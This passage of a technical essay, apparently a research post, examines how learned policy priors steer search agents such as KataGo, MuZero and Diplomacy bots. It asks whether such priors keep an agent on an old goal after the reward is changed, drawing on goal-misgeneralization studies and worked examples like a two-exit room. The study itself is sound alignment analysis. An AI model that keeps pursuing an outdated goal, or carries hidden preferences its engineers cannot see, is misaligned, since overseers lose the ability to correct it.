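| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

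As *c* falls from 10 to 2, the program plays both better and more like a human. Below 2 it keeps getting stronger but matches human moves less often, so in this range the prior makes its play more human but weaker. By the Elo formula, the program is about 145 points weaker at *c* = 2 than at *c* = 0.5 in chess, and about 230 points weaker in Go.

The larger λ is, the more an unpopular move's value must exceed a popular move's for search to visit it more often. Suppose people choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%. The less popular move gets more visits only if its value is higher by more than 2λ × 0.2. With *c* = 2, that is 0.11 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 6 percentage points of winning chances. With *c* = 10, it is about 29 points.

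Some of the lost strength may be unrelated to style, because *c* also controls exploration, and a high *c* directs more simulations to bad moves. The match with human moves is also an imperfect measure of the prior's influence. A moderate amount of search moved the program away from its prior but made its moves match human moves more often, probably because people calculate too. For the same Maia network, the best setting improved the match by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move, where players have more time to think.

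A longer search would weaken the human influence unless *c* rose with it. With *c* = 2 and 800 simulations, λ would be 0.07, the same as in the last row of the table. This may be why earlier researchers, using a standard engine's settings, found that search made Maia much worse at predicting human moves.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues studied the version without communication. Players need each other's help, and several different sets of habits can each be stable if everyone follows them, so which habits work best depends on what the other players do. This differs from chess and Go, where the best play doesn't depend on custom because one side's gain is the other's loss.

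Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, gives each player *i* the objective

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is the player's policy, π<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other players' policies, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the expected reward, and τ<sub>i</sub> is a policy that imitates people, called the anchor. The order of the KL divergence is the opposite of PUCT's, so the best response to fixed opponents has the exponential form, π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*u(a)*/λ). The algorithm repeatedly updates every player's policy against actions sampled from the others, then averages the results. Unlike in PUCT, λ stays the same however long the search runs, so extra computation never removes the anchor's influence.

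An anchor can settle a convention between two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise, so the reward favors neither side. Suppose the anchor keeps right 90% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the only stable outcome is for both to keep right about 98% of the time. With λ = 0.1, keeping left almost always is also stable, but a search that starts from the anchor would settle on the right. A preference for the right can therefore come entirely from the prior and still be worth following, because the other driver has it too.

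In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested the agent against six copies of the human-imitating policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as that policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9% of the available score, against 31.3% for their best agent without the penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

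A small pull towards human play did no harm here and may have helped, probably because the anchor contains information about how the other players behave, as it does for the drivers. It is therefore hard to call the anchor's influence a preference that competes with the reward. Jacob and colleagues describe related work in which other researchers further trained a policy that imitated people, using reward, and cooperation broke down, so the reward alone was not enough to preserve the human conventions.

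The human-imitating policy also restricts the options in every version of this search, because the program considers at most 30 actions per player, all sampled from that policy. Even with λ = 0, an order that people almost never give is unlikely to be on the list, and if it isn't, further search can't find it. Human play therefore still strongly influenced the agents without a penalty. All of them also used a value network trained on human games, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the prior contributed.

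Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the anchor can make a player give up in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither player could gain more than λ log(1/τ<sub>min</sub>) by switching to another strategy, where τ<sub>min</sub> is the anchor's lowest probability for any action. If that probability is 0.001, the limit is 0.69 for λ = 0.1 and 0.007 for λ = 0.001. No such guarantee covers seven-player Diplomacy.

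### KataGo's human-style network

In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, the values also came from human games. The Go program KataGo can instead combine a human-style policy with evaluations from a much stronger source. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains that KataGo's original network learned only from self-play. In July 2024, its developers released a second network that predicts human players' moves. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* describes how this network can run alongside the usual one.

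For play that is human in style but stronger than the people it imitates, KataGo's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, suggests choosing moves at random with probabilities

$$p(a) \propto h(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(a)}{0.5}\right)$$

Here *h(a)* is the human network's probability for the move, and *u(a)* is the utility KataGo's search assigns it. A difference of 0.5 in utility corresponds to about 25 percentage points of win probability, although utility also depends on the score. The formula is the one from Diplomacy with λ = 0.5, and KataGo's name for the setting includes "Pikl".

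Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is better by 0.5. The weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × *e*, or 0.27, for B, so KataGo plays A 77% of the time. More search would make the utilities more accurate without changing λ, so even if KataGo were certain that A was 25 points worse, it would still usually play A. This is the clearest case of choosing style over value, because a strong evaluator measures how much worse the move is and the agent plays it anyway. Users have asked for this, but a prior with an unwanted preference would have the same effect under the same formula.

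KataGo can also use the human network inside the search in two ways. In "weightless" exploration, the search uses some simulations to explore likely human moves without letting them bias its evaluations. In "weightful" exploration, those simulations count towards the averages. If 90% of visits throughout the tree are weightful, the value of a move shifts towards what would happen if people of the chosen rank played on from there. The search then rates a trap highly if most players of that rank would fall into it, even if a strong opponent would avoid it.

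The human policy causes the change by determining which lines count. KataGo's own network still evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines, so an engineer who tested only its value head would find nothing unusual.

The human network can also run alone, supplying both policy and values. It matches players of a given rank most closely, up to fairly strong amateurs, when it evaluates the position once and the move is drawn at random from its policy. With even a few more visits, the program usually plays better than the people it imitates, because the search solves tactics that they would miss. Search quickly removes serious human mistakes, but by the tie-breaking argument, habits that don't affect the result should last much longer.

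Opening fashions may be habits of this sort. The network can imitate professionals from a chosen year, going back to 1800. According to the developer's forum announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the network's predictions for one opening move, an invasion at the corner's 3-3 point, change very sharply between 2017 and 2018, soon after AlphaZero-style programs appeared. The goal of Go was to win in both years, so a prior set to 2016 and one set to 2019 would steer the same search towards different openings.

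The shift could reflect knowledge instead of taste, since professionals may have learned that the invasion was better than they had thought. KataGo's evaluations could help separate the two. If it rates the invasion and the older alternatives equally, the choice of year only breaks a tie. If it rates the invasion clearly higher, a prior from before 2017 favors an older style over stronger moves.

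### Nudging the prior towards an expert

Rajamäe (2026), in *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, gave a chess agent outside guidance while it was still learning. The agent was a version of Gumbel AlphaZero that asked Stockfish for a move in about 5% of positions, where its search results varied most. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish Stockfish's moves from the agent's own. Its score *d(s,a)* is positive for moves that look like Stockfish's, and the search adds it to the policy's logit *h(s,a)*:

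$$h^*(s,a) = h(s,a) + 0.2\,d(s,a)$$

The score enters only the prior, not the value estimate. Its typical spread within a game was about 2.7. If one move scores 2.7 higher than another, the ratio of its prior probability to the other's is multiplied by *e*<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.7.

After equal amounts of self-play, the nudged agent won 75% to 78% of its games against an agent trained by self-play alone. When Rajamäe switched off the discriminator for the match, the same agent still won 67.5% to 71%. Most of the advantage was therefore in the network's weights. The policy head and the value head may both hold some of it, as with Li and colleagues' tactical module.

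The evidence that the nudged agent is stronger is weaker than these win rates suggest. Against other programs on Lichess, the nudged agent was rated 1198 and the self-play agent 1195, each with an uncertainty of about 45 points. The nudged agent had also received more than a million expert moves on top of its self-play.

Rajamäe found that the prior had little influence where the agent was most uncertain. In the 5% of positions with the most variable search results, the nudged agent's search chose moves that were on average 194 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than Stockfish's choice. The prior's own favourite moves were 189 centipawns worse, so searching didn't help. In the less uncertain half of positions, search reduced the average loss from 56 to 44 centipawns. Rajamäe attributes this to large differences in estimated value, which dominate the choice in uncertain positions even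 when the estimates are poor. Such differences would also limit an unwanted preference in the prior, but only where they are large enough to outweigh it.

Stockfish also plays to win, so this experiment mostly transferred skill. An expert with an additional preference, such as keeping the queens on the board, could pass it on in the same way. The discriminator learns only which moves look like the expert's, so it would reward the preference along with the skill. An engineer who checked the agent's reward would not find the preference there, because that reward covers only wins, draws and losses.

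### Preferences that arise in self-play

A self-play prior learns without copying an expert, but it can still develop its own style, because more than one style can win. Jacob and colleagues found that self-play KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched only about 35% to 43% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for their human-imitating network. Superhuman skill can't explain the whole gap, because even the weakest KataGo network played very differently from people.

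According to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, several first moves in 9×9 Go appear to be equally good, but the 4-4 point is probably the most popular of them among strong programs. The programs' priors may be breaking the tie, although small errors in their value estimates could also produce this preference.

An early accident in training could create a lasting preference of this kind. Take two equally good moves that start with equal priors, and suppose the young value head overrates one of them by 0.02 for ten rounds of training. Under the exponential rule with λ = 0.05, those rounds multiply the ratio of their probabilities by

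$$\exp\!\left(\frac{10 \times 0.02}{0.05}\right) = e^4 \approx 55$$

The policy now gives the overrated move about 98%. Once the value head has corrected its error, further rounds leave the ratio unchanged, so the preference stays. Real training is noisier, and what the network learns for other positions could strengthen or erase the preference, but the reward provides no pressure to restore the balance.

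An agent that starts from human play can also keep some of that style after self-play. Jacob and colleagues tested two Diplomacy agents from earlier research on self-play. The one that learned from scratch matched 29.1% of human orders, and the one that started from a human-trained policy matched 37.8%. The two algorithms may differ in other ways. Jacob and colleagues also consider both agents poor at predicting people, so self-play seems to have erased much of the human style.

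Limited exploration can also make a self-play prior hide options. In the forum thread *SL vs RL*, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, argues that AlphaZero's method has a basic flaw because it learns only from games between strong players. The network soon forgets the weak moves of its earliest games, but during a search it often has to refute bad moves that strong players would never make. Coulom says this causes severe problems in Go with ladders, long forced sequences in which one player chases the other's stones across the board.

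A related problem occurs when people analyse games with KataGo, which sometimes misses a good move until the user steps further into the variation. A later version added an experimental feature that retains such discoveries when the user steps back. Either a low prior or a misleading value could cause these blind spots, which show that a strong program can miss a move for reasons unrelated to its objective.

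Training several agents from different random starting weights would help show which of their habits come from the reward. If they all won equally often but some consistently won quickly and others slowly, that difference would come from randomness in training. Swapping the agents' priors while keeping each agent's value head would then test whether the priors carry that difference.

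## Does the prior follow when the reward is changed?

A habit that only breaks ties does not lower an agent's return until its designers change the reward. After that, the policy changes only if searches under the new reward produce different training targets. If the old prior keeps those searches from trying the action that is best under the new reward, further training can strengthen the old habit.

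### Two exits

Suppose an agent can leave a room by either of two exits. The agent learned its policy when only the old exit gave a reward, so the policy assigns that exit a probability of 0.99 and the new exit 0.01. The designers then set the old exit's reward to 0 and the new exit's to 0.5. An engineer has corrected the reward and value heads, so the search will evaluate either exit correctly once it has tried that exit. The policy is unchanged, and untried actions start with a value of 0.

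If the agent acts from the policy head alone, the corrections have no effect. It takes the old exit every time if it plays the most probable action, and 99 times in 100 if it samples.

If the agent searches, the first simulation goes to the old exit and finds that it is worth 0. The new exit's starting value is also 0, so only the exploration bonuses separate the two. After *n* visits to the old exit, the new one catches up when

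$$0.01 \;\ge\; \frac{0.99}{1+n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge 98$$

The exploration constant cancels, so raising it wouldn't make the first visit happen sooner. In general, the search first visits an action with prior *p* in this position after about 1/*p* − 2 simulations.

Once the search tries the new exit, it receives the value of 0.5. With an exploration constant of 1.25, every simulation from then until about the 1,600th goes to the new exit.

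| Simulations | Visits to old exit | Visits to new exit | Exit the agent takes | Training target for new exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Old | 0% |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | Old | 2% |
| 200 | 98 | 102 | New | 51% |
| 800 | 98 | 702 | New | 88% |

MuZero uses 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games, so a prior trained on the old reward would control the choice of action in Atari but not in board games.

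The prior's weight isn't what keeps the 50-simulation agent at the old exit. If the search knew both values, Grill and colleagues' formula would give the new exit about two thirds of the visits. A search that tried each exit once before applying PUCT would give the new exit 33 of the 50 visits, and the agent would take it.

The number of simulations before the search first tries the new exit also depends on the old exit's new reward. If that reward were still 0.1, the first visit to the new exit would come after about 217 simulations. If the designers penalised the old exit with a reward of −0.1, the visit would come after about 44, just within the budget. The penalty helps only if untried actions keep their starting value of 0. In a program that starts them at the lowest value in the tree, the first visit would again take 98 simulations.

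The example assumes a correct value head, which makes the new exit easier to find. Suppose instead that only the reward head is correct, the value head outputs 0 everywhere, and the agent must choose the unlikely direction twice to reach the new exit. The search then needs about 98 visits to the intermediate position before it tries the second step, and only about one in a hundred of the root's visits go to that position. Finding the new exit would take roughly 10,000 simulations.

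### Breaking the loop

For the policy head, the gradient of the training loss with respect to an action's logit is

$$\frac{\partial\, l_{\text{policy}}}{\partial h(a)} = P(a) - \pi(a)$$

Here *h(a)* is the logit, *P(a)* the prior and π(*a*) the action's share of the visits. Training raises the probability of actions whose share exceeds their prior and lowers the probability of the others. After a 50-simulation search, the new exit has a prior of 0.01 and a share of 0, so its probability falls. If the prior fell to 0.005, the search would need about 198 simulations to visit the exit once, and at 0.001 it would need about 998. An agent that keeps training with 50 simulations therefore becomes harder to correct. It also never takes the new exit, so it gathers no experience there.

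Exploration noise usually breaks this loop during training. The program replaces the root's prior with

$$P'(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(a) + \varepsilon\,\eta(a)$$

where η is a random set of probabilities and ε is its weight. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, used a weight of 0.4 to train AlphaZero agents in small mazes. With two exits, this raises the new exit's prior from 0.01 to 0.206 on average, and the search tries it after about three simulations. The noise is much weaker when there are many actions. On an empty Go board, the same weight would add an average of only about 0.001 per move.

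Flattening the prior also works. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling gives the new exit a prior probability of 9%, so the search tries it after about nine simulations and spends 35 of the 50 visits on it. But flattening every prior in the tree also weakens useful guidance in positions where the old policy is still right.

The simplest fix is to force one visit to each action at the root. This takes 2 simulations here and at most 18 in Atari, but 362 of the 800 simulations on an empty Go board. Leela's training search does something similar by treating unvisited root moves as wins.

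### What a correct reward head can and cannot do

Reward and value affect the policy's training only through the visit distribution, apart from side effects in the shared layers. These side effects may change the policy's output, but nothing in the loss directs that change towards rewarded actions.

Freezing a corrected reward head is still useful, because it prevents later training from undoing the correction. But it doesn't constrain the policy directly. If the search never visits the new exit, the policy's gradient is the same whether the reward head predicts 0.5 there or 500. Training the reward head can change the policy indirectly through the layers they share, unless the head is isolated so that its errors no longer adjust those layers.

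Recomputing the policy's targets is more direct. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that searches positions from past games again with the latest network. These new searches supply the policy target in 80% of updates. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) points out that this changes the targets but not the loss function.

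In the two-exit room, an 800-simulation search gives the new exit a target of 88%. If 80% of updates use this target and 20% still use the old target of 0%, the policy settles at the weighted average, about 70%. This changes the agent's usual choice without any new play. But with 50 simulations and no noise, the fresh search repeats the old one and the target stays at 0%.

Reanalyze also doesn't correct the rewards in the stored games. Its value target adds the next five stored rewards to a fresh estimate of the value of what follows. If the old exit gave a reward of 1 when the agent played those games, positions up to five steps before it still get value targets close to 1. The reward head is also still trained on the old rewards. An engineer would have to relabel the stored rewards before training on them, or the corrected heads would gradually relearn the old objective.

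### Changing one reward and watching the agent

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested how MuZero responds to a changed reward. Their method, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), uses a task with two end points. At first, reaching the first end point pays 4 and reaching the second pays 2. After the agent has learned this, the first end point's reward drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small area around the first end point, which it can't leave, so it can observe the change but gets no new experience elsewhere. An ideal planner would work out that it should now head for the second end point from almost everywhere.

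Finally, the agent trains across the whole task, and the researchers measure how much training it needs before it reliably reaches the second end point:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

*f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of test runs that end at the second end point, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that adapts immediately has a regret of zero.

The experiment used a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Sarsa(λ), which has no model of its environment, had a regret of 7,300 steps. MuZero's regret depended strongly on the amount of noise in the prior at the root of its search tree.

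| Weight of the noise | Regret with 3 imagined steps in training (thousands) | Regret with 5 imagined steps in training (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Raising the noise weight from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the regret by about 60%. For agents that learned the final task from scratch, the same change cut it by only 27% with three imagined steps and 16% with five. The extra noise therefore helped more when the agent had to unlearn earlier behaviour, as one would expect if a stale prior were part of the problem. But the noise also changed what experience the agent gathered and what its value head learned during the earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. At weights of 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer learned the right behaviour.

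Using 100 simulations instead of 50 made little difference. This doesn't rule out the prior as the cause, because in the two-exit room the agent also takes the old exit with either budget.

van Seijen and colleagues tentatively blame parts of MuZero whose predictions depend on its past behaviour. They tested the idea in a small grid world, using models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. The longer predictions assume that the agent will go on behaving as it did in training. The one-step model had a regret of 1.68 thousand steps, compared with 24.87 thousand for the two-step model and 34.77 thousand for the five-step model. None of these agents had a policy network, so old behaviour can persist through a model's predictions alone.

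Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think stored value targets explain part of MuZero's failure, though they didn't rerun MuZero to check. Ordinary MuZero saves the search's value estimate with each position and later trains on it. While the agent is confined to the area around the first end point, the targets for positions outside that area don't change. Reanalyze should reduce the problem, because it replaces the saved estimate with a fresh one.

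Wan and colleagues also tested two other agents that learn models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated robot arm with two targets, and both failed to adapt. PlaNet has no policy network and chooses actions by comparing thousands of possible sequences in its model, so its failure can't come from a stale prior. The likely cause was inaccurate reward predictions. When the agents kept their old experience, they continued to overestimate the first target's reward, and when the researchers cleared that experience, the agents forgot the rewards elsewhere.

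Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, fixed this by changing only which experience the agents kept. When new experience arrives, their method discards the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood and keeps the rest. Both agents then came close to the best possible score. With the usual large store of experience, DreamerV2 had predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first target, where the true reward was 1. The method lowered that prediction to about 1 without erasing the other predictions.

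DreamerV2 has a policy network, and its policy followed the corrected reward predictions without a reset. DreamerV2 learns this policy from futures generated by its model, so a change in predicted reward can reach the policy without passing through PUCT's visit counts. The result shows that a learned policy can follow a new reward, but MuZero's, which Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues didn't test, might not do so as easily.

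A low score after the reward change also doesn't prove that an agent still pursues its old goal. In one of Wan and colleagues' grid-world tests, Sarsa(λ) kept heading for the first end point and collected its reduced reward. Two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth, reached neither end point, and scored worse than Sarsa(λ), although their behaviour showed less sign of the old goal.

### When the old policy helps

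In the experiment that comes closest to isolating the prior, keeping it helped. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, trained a version of MuZero on a curiosity reward, which the agent gets for reaching situations it can't yet predict. They then switched to the ordinary rewards of Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements such as gathering resources and building tools. After a million steps with the new reward, the agent that kept everything it had learned scored 16.4, compared with 4.4 for one that started from scratch.

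To find out which parts mattered, they reset more and more of the network before the switch. Resetting the learned model of the game hurt performance. Resetting the policy, value and reward heads that read real observations hurt it further, and this loss seemed to come mostly from the policy head. With the policy head reset, the agent did equally well whether or not it kept the old value and reward heads.

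So behaviour learned under one reward can carry over to another through the policy head. The carry-over helped here because curiosity had taught the agent to do many things that Crafter also rewards, and probably because no single habit dominated the policy. The benefit may not extend to a policy that puts 99% of its probability on the wrong exit. Walker and colleagues also let the whole agent keep learning, so they measured how useful the old policy was as a starting point, not how long its old aims lasted.

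### Correcting the critic may not correct the policy

In agents without search, the closest comparison is between the policy, or actor, and the value estimate, or critic. In the coin-collecting agent described earlier, the actor kept moving right even though the critic valued the end wall most. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate did not differ significantly depending on whether a coin was present.

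*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the mismatch to differences in how the two parts tend to generalise, and adds that these differences could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. That case would match the engineer's problem, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because its critic was also wrong and nobody corrected it.

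The agent ignored the coin much less often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why such a small share might not always be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, the old and new goals require different behaviour in 2% of levels, and training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.03 of the best possible. A policy that pursues the old goal in every level loses at most 0.02 on average, so it meets this criterion. The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to find it.

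An engineer who retrains a policy on a new reward should therefore include many situations in which the old and new goals conflict. Otherwise, the policy could score well on average while still pursuing the old goal.

### How much retraining can restore

Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's transformer further by self-play without search, which gives some evidence of how far retraining can raise the probability of a neglected move. In most of the puzzles it newly solved, the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. The new exit's probability of 0.01 would be well below that.

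Their method learns about a move only when the policy samples it. With values of 0 and 0.5 for the two exits, the average push on the new exit's logit under this kind of training is

$$P(\text{new})\,\big[Q(\text{new}) - V\big] = 0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.005) \approx 0.005$$

where *V* is the average value under the current policy. Distilling an 800-simulation search gives a push of 0.88 − 0.01, or 0.87, about 175 times as strong. So the threshold of 0.05 needn't apply to an agent that retrains with search, provided that the search tries the action. If it doesn't, distillation does worse than sampling, because it pushes the probability down.

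The threshold isn't a general limit, even without search. The training was short, and its best-performing versions penalised departures from the original policy. The network was still rewarded for winning, and it trained on its own games rather than on the puzzles. Longer training on positions where the neglected move matters might recover more.

### The cost of each remedy

Retraining the policy on relabelled games preserves most of its skill. The main drawback is computing time, because every stored position needs a new search. That search has to use noise, forced visits or a large enough budget. Relabelling may be enough for AlphaZero, which has the exact rules. MuZero would probably also need new experience of unfamiliar actions, because He and colleagues found that its model is unreliable for behaviour outside its training data.

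Resetting the policy head immediately removes the 0.99, but also everything the head had learned about which actions are worth considering. Walker and colleagues' results suggest that losing this information can slow learning considerably, even when the reward has changed. The shared layers also keep features that the old policy helped to shape, so some of its influence may remain after a reset. Resetting makes most sense when there are few actions, or when the old and new goals have little in common.

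Searching without the prior requires no retraining, but the agent has to search more at every move. It also relies more on its other components, and MuZero's search failed in two of three tasks when it used a uniform prior.

Tamassia and Böhmer's maze experiments show that a stale value head can hurt search even without the prior. Their agents had to cross an 8-by-8 grid with two walls, each with one gap. After training, the researchers moved one or both gaps but left the goal and the networks unchanged. Dropping the prior helped in some mazes where one gap had moved. When both had moved, ordinary search did badly with or without the prior, even with fairly large budgets.

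The value head still gave high estimates to positions next to the closed gaps, so the search kept simulating moves into the wall. With a discount of 0.95, each failed step lowered the estimate by only 5%. The researchers solved all the mazes with a modified search. It removed the exploration bonus and the prior with it, kept its tree from one move to the next, and did not revisit positions within a simulation. When revisits were allowed, performance in the hardest mazes fell almost to zero. These tests show how an agent can get stuck on an old route, but they don't show that it kept an old goal, because the goal never changed.
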